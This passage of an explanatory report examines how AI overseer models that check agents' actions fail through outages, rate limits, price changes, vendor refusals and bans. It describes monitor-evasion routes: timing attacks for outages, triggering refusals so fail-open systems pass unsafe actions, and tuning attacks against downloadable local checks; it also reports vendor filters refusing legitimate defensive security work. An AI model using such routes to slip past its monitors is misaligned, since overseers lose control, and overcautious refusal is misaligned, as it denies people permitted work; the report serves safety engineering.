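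Failing closed also has a weakness, because anyone who can interrupt the overseer can stop the work. A related attack works without an outage. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* describes research in which strings of about 30 characters, hidden in a shared prompt template, made Llama Guard 3 wrongly block over 97% of the requests that contained them. Failing open would not have helped, because the guard model was still answering.

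### Ways to keep some work going

An operator can often avoid both extremes. The simplest alternative is to queue actions until the overseer is back. An hour's delay would rarely matter for the hospital's letters, but a queue works badly for a robot arm halfway through a task, or for an agent whose next ten steps depend on the blocked one. After a complete 36-hour outage, the organisation would also have 3,600 requests waiting. If its quota allowed 400 reviews an hour while 100 new requests arrived, it would need another 12 hours to catch up. Some of the actions would be out of date by then, so the software should check that each still makes sense before running it.

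Claude Code asks a person for approval when a conversation grows too long. This works for a handful of requests, but at one every nine seconds the person would probably approve them without reading. Even under lighter loads, people are poor at spotting actions that should be denied. If people covering for the overseer did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, they would catch only about one in seven of those actions.

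When the overseer fails, a system can also let the agent keep reading, searching and drafting but not send, buy or delete anything. This suits work that is mostly preparation, and it is close to what Claude Code's exemptions already achieve.

Stored verdicts can cover some requests while the checker is down. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* recommends keeping each verdict for a short time and reusing it when the same input recurs under the same policy and checker version. This helps with repeated inputs, such as a test command that an agent runs fifty times a day, but not with new ones, such as a new letter to a new patient.

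### A second overseer

A second overseer can keep the checks running at full strength. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets an operator list guardrails in order, so that another one runs if the first fails. In LiteLLM's example, however, the stricter filter also runs when the lightweight one has blocked something, and the stricter filter's approval is final. A weak backup in that position could overturn a correct denial. An operator who wants a backup only for outages has to distinguish a block from a failure to answer.

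If both overseers are up 99.5% of the time and fail independently, they are down together 0.0025% of the time. The organisation would then miss 1.8 reviews a month instead of 360, and would miss about one denial every five years. Failing closed would have almost no downside, since availability would return to 99.9%.

However, it is a strong assumption that the two overseers' outages are independent. If a tenth of each overseer's downtime came from causes that also took down the other, the organisation would miss about 37 reviews a month, twenty times as many as with independent outages.

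Two models from the same vendor are the most likely to fail together. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) describes a fault on 9 November 2026 that affected 14 parts of the company's API at once, including Moderations and the two main interfaces for requesting answers from its models. Claude Code can fall back from one Claude model to another, but Anthropic's notice of 23 November covered all the current ones. Reaching the same model through a cloud partner might help more. Anthropic's status page lists the cloud platforms separately, and the notice does not list them as affected, although that doesn't prove they were working.

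Different vendors can share suppliers too. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, it began to fail at 11:20 UTC after a change to a database's permissions (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). ChatGPT went down and Claude reportedly had problems during the outage, which lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

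Outages at different vendors can also coincide without any known common cause. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic had an incident from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI had one from 14:58 to 16:55, an overlap of 78 minutes. xAI's Grok was also failing that day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the vendors had identified no common cause. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* reports that OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error and xAI attributed its own to an outage at its Memphis computer centre.

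Two independent services with 99.5% uptime would be down together for about 13 minutes a year, so 78 minutes in one afternoon is a lot. The comparison is rough because either incident may have been only a partial outage. OpenAI's incident involved ChatGPT and Codex, so a backup overseer on its API may have kept working. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) argues that switching models does little when several services fail at once.

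Outside overseers also all depend on the operator's own internet connection, which vendors' uptime figures do not cover. If the hospital's line goes down, the hospital cannot reach any of them.

A local backup avoids that problem. An open overseer on the hospital's own server may well fail together with the working model, but then the working model produces nothing to check. The backup can be worth having even if it is much weaker than the frontier overseer. If it caught only half of what the frontier overseer would have denied, it would reduce the missed denials from 3.5 a month to fewer than two. If an attacker waits for an outage, though, the backup would be the only check, and its recall would matter a great deal.

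### Slow answers and rate limits

An overseer can be running normally and still be unavailable to a particular customer. Anthropic's API returns one error code when it is short of capacity for all customers and another when a customer has exceeded its request limit. A customer's prepaid credit can also run out. In all three cases the safety layer gets no verdict, but only the general shortage is likely to show up on a status page.

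Providers sometimes enforce spending limits by mistake. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), Anthropic reported on 7 October 2026 that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits and refused their requests.

The example organisation needs about seven verdicts a minute during office hours, but agents don't spread their requests evenly. Fifty agents that start work at nine o'clock may reach the limit together. If the agents also use the same vendor account for other tasks, they compete with the overseer for the quota. A separate account or reserved quota for the overseer would prevent that.

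A slow answer counts as a missing one once the software stops waiting. LiteLLM's example allows five seconds and one retry, so a check takes at most ten seconds before the failure setting applies. Claude Code's general defaults for requests allow ten minutes per attempt and up to ten retries, so a user would wait 110 minutes for an error if every attempt ran to its limit. A short limit reduces delays but turns more slow answers into failures, and a system that fails open then allows more unchecked actions.

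An overseer can cause an incident just by slowing down. On 2 December 2025, the cloud company DigitalOcean detected delays in its guardrail service at 20:07 UTC, and a fix had largely ended them by 23:21 (*Guardrails Service Disruption Impacting Customers*, 2025). In the meantime, agents with guardrails attached could take a long time to respond. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* points out that teams often give the checker much less computing capacity than the model it checks, so the checker slows down first when traffic rises. The post recommends including the checks in load tests. This is good advice for a rented overseer too, since a test would reveal the customer's limits before heavy traffic reaches them.

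### Which default suits which work

Failing closed suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as sending a patient's file outside the hospital, deleting records or paying an invoice. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds or send emails, where one missed attack may do far more harm than an hour without service. Failing closed is also better when outsiders can influence what the agent reads, because they may be able to time an attack for when the overseer is down.

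The case for failing open is strongest when delay is dangerous. If the hospital's model drafts an alert that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, holding the alert back because an outside service is busy could do more harm than any likely error in the text. Failing open is also reasonable when someone checks the outputs later and mistakes are easy to reverse. In the example, the overseer could review the 360 missed requests once it was back, and staff could undo the three or four bad ones.

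The same post suggests letting a filter for obvious personal details fail open, arguing that a short lapse is recoverable. That may be true inside one company's systems, but a diagnosis in a hospital letter can't be taken back once it has reached the wrong person.

Failing closed can also backfire if it stops people's work too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approval requests leads some Codex users to switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Staff who lose a morning to a provider's outage may similarly turn the check off and leave it off. A queue or a local backup makes that less tempting.

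One system can use different defaults for different actions. The hospital could hold outgoing letters until a verdict arrives, let internal summaries through for later review, and send urgent alerts to a doctor at once with a note that no overseer has checked them.

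## What does the overseer cost, and what happens when the price changes?

Even an overseer that never goes down protects only the actions its operator can afford to send it. Vendors charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so the monthly cost is:

cost = actions × share reviewed × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

The example organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, and 7.2% of them need a verdict from the overseer. Suppose the overseer reads 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 English words) and writes 300 for each review. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each review costs 2.4 cents for reading and 0.45 cents for writing. The 72,000 reviews then cost $2,052 a month. Checking every action would cost $28,500, so the sandbox cuts the bill by 93%.

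The next table shows what the same token counts cost at list prices from autumn 2026. The prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Overseer | Input / output price per million tokens | One review | 72,000 reviews | 1,000,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 7.6 cents | $5,472 | $76,000 |
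| Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 3.8 cents | $2,736 | $38,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | 2.85 cents | $2,052 | $28,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 1.9 cents | $1,368 | $19,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.95 cents | $684 | $9,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.095 cents | $68 | $950 |

Models split text into tokens differently, so the real cost gaps between vendors may be larger or smaller than their per-token prices suggest. Anthropic changed how it splits text with Opus 4.7, so the same text can cost a different amount even at the same price per token.

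All of these overseers are cheap compared with human reviewers. At 30 seconds per request, people would need 600 hours to review the 72,000 monthly requests, which would cost $12,000 at $20 an hour.

### Why most of the money goes on reading

Input tokens account for 84% of the overseer's cost in the example. An output token costs five times as much as an input token in every row of the table, but the overseer reads 27 tokens for every one it writes. Its verdict takes only a few words, while the evidence it reads includes the policy, the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

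The overseer also rereads much of that evidence for every verdict. If an agent needs 40 reviews in one session and its record grows by 500 tokens before each, the overseer will have read 410,000 tokens by the end, although the finished record is only 20,000 tokens long.

Writing costs more if the overseer reasons at length, because vendors charge for reasoning as output. If the overseer wrote 1,600 tokens per review, writing would cost as much as reading. Claude Code's two-stage check avoids most of that reasoning, but in the example this could save at most the 16% spent on writing, since the overseer still reads everything.

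With prompt caching, the vendor stores its processed version of text that many requests share and charges less when a later request reuses it. An overseer's instructions and policy are well suited to caching because they rarely change. If they make up 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens, Gemini 4 Neon's price for that part drops from $3 to $0.15 per million tokens, and the organisation's monthly cost falls by half, to $1,026.

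Storing the text can cost extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. From 12 January 2027, Google Cloud will charge 1.25 times the input price to store text for Neon. Even storing the organisation's 5,000 tokens again every five minutes, day and night, would add only about $160 a month.

Vendors can change the price of reusing already processed (cached) text without changing the base price. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the base price at $10 and $50 but cut the price of cached text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That is a large price cut for an overseer that reads mostly cached text.

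Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. That discount would suit a review of last night's letters, but it is no use for a check that has to finish before an action runs, such as sending a letter.

### How prices have moved

In a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, $2,052 of reviews would cost $158 a year later.

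It is unknown whether oversight gets cheaper at that rate. Emberson and Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and the rate can vary greatly even between similar tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

An operator also benefits only by switching to a cheaper model that does the job equally well. If an operator had always used Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the 72,000 reviews would have cost $10,260 a month with Opus 4.1 in mid-2025 and $3,420 with the Opus models that followed. The monthly cost would have risen to $6,840 when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, then fallen to $5,472 with Fable 5.2 in November.

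The price of the cheapest available model can rise too. In October 2025, Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 3 at $0.25 and $1.25. A year later, Haiku 3 was no longer on the price list, and Haiku 3.5 was available only through two cloud partners. The cheapest Claude model Anthropic itself still served was Haiku 4.5, at four times Haiku 3's price. Haiku 4.5 is a better model, but the improvement doesn't help an operator for whom Haiku 3 was good enough.

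Other increases come from promotions that end:

| Date | Change | Cost of 72,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to October 2026 | Haiku 3 leaves Anthropic's price list; operator moves to Haiku 4.5 | $171 → $684 |
| 1 December 2026 | Promotion on Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon ends | $1,368 → $2,736 |
| 1 January 2027 | Promotion on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash ends | $513 → $1,026 |
| 1 March 2027 | OpenAI doubles its surcharged "Ultrafast" rate for GPT-6.2 Sol | $4,104 → $8,208 |

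An operator that can switch vendors could avoid most of these, for example by moving to GPT-6 Luna after losing Haiku 3. Luna is cheaper than Haiku 3 ever was. But Claude Code accepts only Claude models as overseers, and Codex accepts only OpenAI's, so their users can't switch vendors.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the overseer's tokens, and said it planned to do the same for its enterprise and cloud customers. The check is free only when the working model is also Claude. An organisation that runs an open-weight model and sends the model's actions to Claude through the API pays the full price. OpenAI has replaced an earlier charging scheme for ChatGPT with per-token rates, under which longer requests cost more.

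### How a price rise weakens the check

A company whose agents take a million actions a month can probably afford another $1,368. A small clinic, or an operator that checks every action, may not be able to. If the budget stays fixed, it will cover less checking, even if nobody decides to turn the checker off.

Suppose the organisation used Gemini 4 Argon and had budgeted $1,368 a month when the price doubled on 1 December. It could then pay for only 36,000 reviews. If it chose which requests to review at random and let the rest through, an overseer with 90% recall would catch 45% of unsafe requests. At the earlier upper estimate of about 780 unsafe requests a month, the number getting through would rise from 78 to 429. Pre-approving narrow, routine commands instead would do much less harm, since few of the skipped reviews would have ended in a denial.

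The organisation could instead keep all 72,000 reviews, but to stay within budget it would have to cut the text sent with each from 8,000 tokens to 3,250. The cut may remove the message in which the user forbade the action, or the web page that led the agent to attempt it. Sending less text isn't always worse, as Anthropic found when it withheld the agent's explanations from its overseer, but Anthropic chose what to leave out by testing. Software that drops the oldest messages would remove the user's original request first.

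Or it could choose a cheaper overseer, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, and keep both the reviews and the text. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, twice as many unsafe requests would get through. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models made better reviewers, so a cheaper model that is also weaker will probably be a worse reviewer. A newer model at the lower price may be just as good, but the only way to know is to test it.

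In all three cases the overseer keeps running and the monthly bill looks normal. An operator could notice the change by tracking the share of actions reviewed and the length of the text sent, and by testing the overseer on a fixed set of unsafe actions after each cost-cutting change.

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, illustrates the pressure to cut back on checking when it uses many tokens. A customer whose usage chart was dominated by auto-review asked whether the reviews counted against paid usage and whether they could be turned off. Another user replied that if the reviews used too many tokens, the customer could disable auto-review and approve actions by hand, or loosen the policies. OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first. The thread includes no cost figures and doesn't show how often customers follow such advice.

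### Putting a local check in front

The main way to cut the cost without skipping reviews is to have a cheap local model check everything and send only the items it flags to the frontier overseer, which makes the final decision on them. The rest run without the overseer checking them.

The system blocks an unsafe action only if the local check and the overseer both catch it. If the local check catches 90% of unsafe actions and the overseer catches 95% of those it receives, the pair catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The pair can't catch more than 90%, however good the overseer is.

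The 85.5% catch rate holds only if the two models' misses are independent. If the overseer's 5% of misses all fell among the actions the local check had already missed, the pair would catch 90%. If the two never missed the same action, the pair would catch 85%. Shared blind spots therefore do less damage here than with a backup overseer, which is useful only if it works when the first overseer fails.

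False alarms become less common, because a safe request is blocked only if both models wrongly flag it. If the local check has a 10% false alarm rate, the overseer has a 0.9% rate, and their errors are independent, the pair would wrongly block about 0.09% of safe requests.

The saving depends mainly on how many safe requests the local check escalates. The next table uses the 2.85-cent review and 780 unsafe requests among the 72,000:

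| Local check | Requests escalated | Overseer cost | Unsafe requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72,000 | $2,052 | 39 |
| 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 7,824 | $223 | 113 |
| 99% recall, 30% false alarms | 22,138 | $631 | 46 |

The 90% check saves $1,829 a month compared with having no local check, but it lets through 74 more unsafe requests, so the organisation saves about $25 for each. The saving isn't worth it if even one in a thousand of those requests does $25,000 of damage. The 99% check escalates almost three times as many requests as the 90% check but lets through only seven more unsafe ones than the overseer alone. A local check that decides which requests reach the overseer should therefore flag generously, because a false alarm costs three cents and an unsafe request it misses never reaches the overseer.

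Caching reduces the savings from doing fewer reviews. At 72,000 reviews a month, the overseer gets a request every 36 seconds, so its instructions stay in the cache. At 7,824, it gets one about every five and a half minutes, so a five-minute cache will often have expired. The 7,824 reviews would then cost $223, compared with at most about $1,190 for 72,000 with caching, a saving of only about $13 for each additional case missed.

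An attacker can push the local check's recall far below its average. Anyone can download an open model and test attacks on it until one passes, and that attack will never reach the frontier overseer. Fixed rules can limit the damage by requiring the overseer to check every payment, every deletion and every message to a new recipient, regardless of the local model's result.

The operator can also escalate a random sample of the requests the local check passed, to find out what the check misses. The sample needs to be fairly large. In the 90% case, about 78 of the 64,000 unflagged requests are unsafe, so a 1% sample would usually contain one or none of them. A 10% sample would contain about eight and cost $183 a month.

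A local check can also widen coverage instead of saving money. Suppose it screens all 1,000,000 actions, including those inside the sandbox, and escalates the most suspicious 7.2%. The frontier overseer still reviews 72,000 actions for $2,052. Some requests to leave the sandbox would no longer get a frontier review, unless the operator always escalated them.

### When a local GPU costs less

All of these savings assume that the local check runs on hardware the organisation already has. A small guard model might fit beside the working model, but a larger one may need its own GPU. Renting one at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $1,440 a month, leaving only $389 of the $1,829 saving. If the organisation was already using caching, the rent would turn the saving into a loss.

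If an open overseer running on the GPU completely replaces the frontier one, the break-even volume is the GPU's monthly cost divided by the frontier overseer's cost per review. If staff spend ten hours a month on maintenance at $80 an hour, the rented GPU costs $2,240 a month in all. An owned GPU might cost $30,000 and last three years, which is $833 a month. Electricity adds $108 (one kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour), and the same staff time brings the total to $1,741. These figures are illustrative, not market prices.

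| Closed overseer | Cost per review | Break-even with rented GPU | Break-even with owned GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.6 cents | 29,500 reviews a month | 22,900 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2.85 cents | 78,600 | 61,100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon with caching | 1.43 cents | 157,000 | 122,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.095 cents | Never | Never |

The last row depends on the GPU's speed. If each review takes four seconds, the GPU can handle at most 648,000 a month, and even an owned GPU in constant use costs 0.15 cents per review before staff time. A small closed model can therefore be cheaper than any local one, so an operator concerned only with price has little reason to replace the closed model.

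At 72,000 reviews a month, the organisation is close to the break-even point between renting a GPU and paying for Gemini 4 Argon, so a vendor's pricing decision can change which is cheaper. Before 1 December, a rented GPU was cheaper only above about 118,000 reviews a month. When the promotion ended, that threshold fell to about 59,000. Renting is clearly cheaper for an operator that wants to check all 1,000,000 actions. Two rented GPUs and the same staff time would cost $3,680, compared with $28,500 for Neon, or about half that with caching.

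Better hardware alone will cut the cost of local checking by far less than 13-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Most of the fall in the cost of a given ability must therefore come from better models and software. An operator that owns its GPU can benefit from these by loading a better open model when one is released.

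The break-even calculation does not account for any difference in recall between the two overseers. Suppose the organisation replaced Gemini 4 Argon at its December price with an open overseer on a rented GPU, and recall fell from 95% to 85%. Each month it would save $496 and let through 78 more unsafe requests, a saving of about $6 per additional unsafe request.

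## What happens when the vendor refuses, restricts or withdraws access?

An overseer that is running and affordable can still fail to answer. The vendor's filters may refuse a single item, the vendor or a government may cut off a whole group of customers, or the vendor may close the service for everyone. In recent cases, the warning operators received has ranged from none to most of a year.

### When the overseer refuses to read the evidence

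An overseer has to read an item to judge it, so the vendor's filter may refuse the request if the item contains dangerous material, even though the operator only wants to know whether to allow it. For example, a letter from the hospital's poisons unit may state how much of a drug is fatal. A coding agent's command may include attack code, either because the agent is testing a defence or because someone has hijacked it.

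According to Anthropic, a safety check separate from auto mode can refuse the request that Claude Code sends to its overseer. Claude Code then blocks the action and shows a message under it that the check "had no usable answer", but leaves the action off the list of recent denials. Someone at the keyboard would see the message, but an operator who judged the overseer by counting entries in the list would miss every such refusal.

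Vendors refuse some harmless material on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that screen requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and a classifier it added in June 2026 flags routine coding and debugging even more often. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. If the same happened to an overseer's requests, a model the operator might never have tested would judge some of the riskiest items.

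The clearest public example of such refusals comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker who had breached its systems. The models were analysing past events, not approving actions. Hugging Face first tried closed frontier models, but the vendors' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, never left the company's systems.

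Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face report, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Passing Fable's blocked requests to Opus would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

Hugging Face got no notice, and an operator whose overseer refuses an item won't get any either. A local deployment would lose relatively few verdicts to refusals, but they could be the important ones. Suppose the vendor's filter refuses 360 of the example organisation's 72,000 monthly requests, the same number that would go unreviewed at 99.5% uptime. If random outages had caused the 360 missed reviews, the overseer would have denied only three or four of those requests. But if a tenth of the 780 unsafe requests trigger the filter, 78 of the 360 refused requests are unsafe. A system that fails open would let all 78 through, including about 70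 that an overseer with 90% recall would have stopped.

If the system fails open, an attacker could trigger a refusal by adding alarming text to a malicious request, instead of waiting for an outage.

Retrying after a refusal rarely helps, since the filter will usually react to the same text in the same way. The software should log refusals separately from outages and denials, and pass the refused items to a person or another overseer. Claude Code users can also pre-approve a particular command, but that command then goes unchecked.

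An open overseer is useful here partly because it may refuse less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, which is less of a worry if the model only reads the material and answers "allow" or "block" than if it carries out the task itself. Hugging Face found that GLM-5.2 would read attack code, but that isn't evidence that it would judge an agent's actions accurately.

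### Customers in the wrong place or with the wrong owner

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, using the API from any other country, or offering access there, can get an account blocked or suspended. The rule on offering access matters to a company whose headquarters runs the safety layer for local models in several countries, because serving one branch in an unsupported country could leave every branch without a checker.

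In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers about two weeks' notice that it would begin blocking traffic from unsupported regions on 9 July, strictly enforcing a policy it already had. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that developers in China received the warnings and that Alibaba and Zhipu AI encouraged them to switch to Chinese models. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who tried to comply but had several API keys and could not tell which ones the traffic came from. With a separate key for the overseer, a developer could at least tell whether a warning concerns the safety layer.

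Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also bars any customer in which firms based in an unsupported region, such as China, hold a majority stake, even if they hold it through other companies. The customer's own location makes no difference. The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder.

Under this rule, a German manufacturer bought by a Chinese group could lose its overseer. It could keep running its downloaded model but could no longer send the model's actions to Claude for checking. Anthropic's reasons are that governments can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to develop rival models. An overseer's short verdicts would be of limited use for either purpose, but the notice makes no exception for safety checks.

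### What the Pentagon required of contractors

A company can also lose access to its checker because one of its own customers forbids it to use the vendor's model. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 4 March, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that its products were a supply-chain risk, with immediate effect, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while forbidding contractors to use it.

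The Pentagon acted under two laws. A federal court in California suspended one designation in March, but the other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, stayed in force. According to *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a July guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, companies with defence contracts generally had to look for Anthropic products in their work on covered contracts, report any they found within three business days and plan how to deal with the risk. Purely commercial use remained legal.

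The demands varied by office. Some asked contractors to tick a box saying whether they used Anthropic's products on a contract. Others asked about subcontractors, future plans and whether any deliverable was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic's technology, and some wanted a commitment to remove it by a fixed date. A false answer could be a crime. Mayer Brown advised contractors to check each request against their contract and to certify only what they had verified.

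An overseer is easy to miss in such a search because the customer receives none of its output. Suppose a contractor's local model writes maintenance instructions for the Pentagon, and Claude checks them. The contractor could keep the local model but would probably have to remove the check, at least for that contract. It could still use Claude to check the same model's work for an airline.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the California court struck down the parallel designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge in that case also blocked an order that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

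On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, contractors have to treat the designation as binding.

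### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A restriction on some customers can lead a vendor to cut off all of them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

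The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform the next day, and access through its cloud partners was to follow.

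Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so an operator could have moved its overseer back to Opus 4.8. An operator with no alternative in place would have gone without verdicts for about 19 days, or 45,600 requests for the example organisation. If those requests waited in a queue, clearing them would take more than six days with the spare capacity assumed earlier. If they went through unchecked, about 490 would be unsafe, compared with the roughly 50 unsafe requests that an overseer with 90% recall would normally miss.

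### A checker that closes for good

Google's Jigsaw unit is closing Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Publishers and online platforms use it to moderate discussions. Like OpenAI's Moderation API, it is a much narrower checker than a frontier model. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. It cites advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool and a change in Jigsaw's mission as the reasons.

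Users had at least ten months' notice of the closure, because the announcement came before a February 2026 deadline it set for requesting access or a higher quota. After that deadline, an operator with growing traffic could have run out of capacity long before the service closed. Jigsaw told users it would not help them move directly to another service, and said only that various tools inspired by Perspective exist.

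An operator that switches to another checker has to reset the score at which text is blocked. Suppose a newspaper runs a local model that drafts replies to readers, and its software blocks any draft that Google's Perspective scores above 0.8. Another classifier's 0.8 may be far stricter or far more lenient. The newspaper needs to send a few thousand drafts to both services and find the threshold at which the new one blocks roughly the same share. It has to do this before Perspective shuts down, because nobody outside Google can score new text with it afterwards. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for researchers too, who relied on this one closed tool for measurement.

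If the newspaper had used a downloaded guard model, its developer could have stopped updating it but could not have switched it off. The model would have gradually become outdated as slang and forms of abuse changed, and the newspaper could have chosen when to replace it.

### Who should have the final say?

The vendor's best argument is that it knows things about its model that a customer cannot easily find out. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, which is more testing than any hospital could do. A vendor can also notice the same suspicious request from many accounts, while each deployer sees only its own traffic. And the victims of a model-assisted cyberattack are usually outsiders, so a customer's willingness to accept the risk doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic also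 appealed to its knowledge of the technology in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Deployers know why a request was made. Hugging Face's staff knew that they were defending their own systems, but the filter received only the attack commands. Deployers also suffer when the vendor's model doesn't answer. The appeals court's majority took this seriously, citing the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. But the deployer may be the one misusing the model, and most customers have far less power over a vendor than the Pentagon does.

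David Sacks, a White House adviser, used the Hugging Face case to argue that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The argument has some force where an open model is as good, since an attacker can download it too. Anthropic similarly noted in June that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But Sacks's argument doesn't justify removing limits on abilities that open models lack. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

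Much of this dispute concerns models that carry out the task themselves. A vendor has less reason to refuse when its model only gives a verdict, because "block" helps an attacker much less than working attack code does. But anyone can write "you are a safety reviewer" above a malicious request, and a long explanation of why an attack would fail could help someone make it work. A vendor could reduce both problems by approving particular customers for oversight and limiting the answer to a verdict and a category.

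In its response to the June order, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. An operator could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of process when a filter stops its overseer from answering.

It makes sense for the vendor to decide what its model will answer and for the deployer to decide what to do with an item when it gets no answer. But the deployer has little real choice if it has no other way to check the item.

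### How well the remedies hold up

The usual remedies are a contract that requires better notice, access through several cloud providers, a second closed-model vendor, and an open-weight checker kept ready as a backup. Each works better for some kinds of lost access than for others.

| Event | Notice in contract | Another cloud | Another closed vendor | Open overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's filter refuses an item | No help | Probably no help | May help | Helps if it will read the item |
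| Regional or ownership ban | Helps if the vendor agrees to it | Depends on the cloud's terms | Helps only if its rules differ | Helps |
| Pentagon designation | No help | No help | Helps | Helps if the customer accepts the model |
| Order against Fable 5 | No help | No help | Helps, with some risk of a similar order | Helps |
| Perspective API closes | Users already had months | No help | Helps after new tests | Helps after new tests |

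Contract terms can delay a vendor's own decision to end a service. Google Cloud's terms set a minimum period between announcing the end of a service and shutting it down. The period is one year for an AI feature that Google began to phase out on 16 March 2026. But the policy covers only the services listed in the terms. Nor could any promise from Anthropic have delayed the government's order in June. Mayer Brown notes that contractors who had to remove Claude might be able to recover some of the cost. That money could help pay for a replacement, but the contractor would still have to find and test one.

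A contract might also exempt an operator from some of the vendor's filters. Anthropic gives a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. An operator whose overseer regularly reads attack code would benefit from such an arrangement. But the June order cut off Mythos 5 as well, and on 26 June the government restored access only for certain US organisations.

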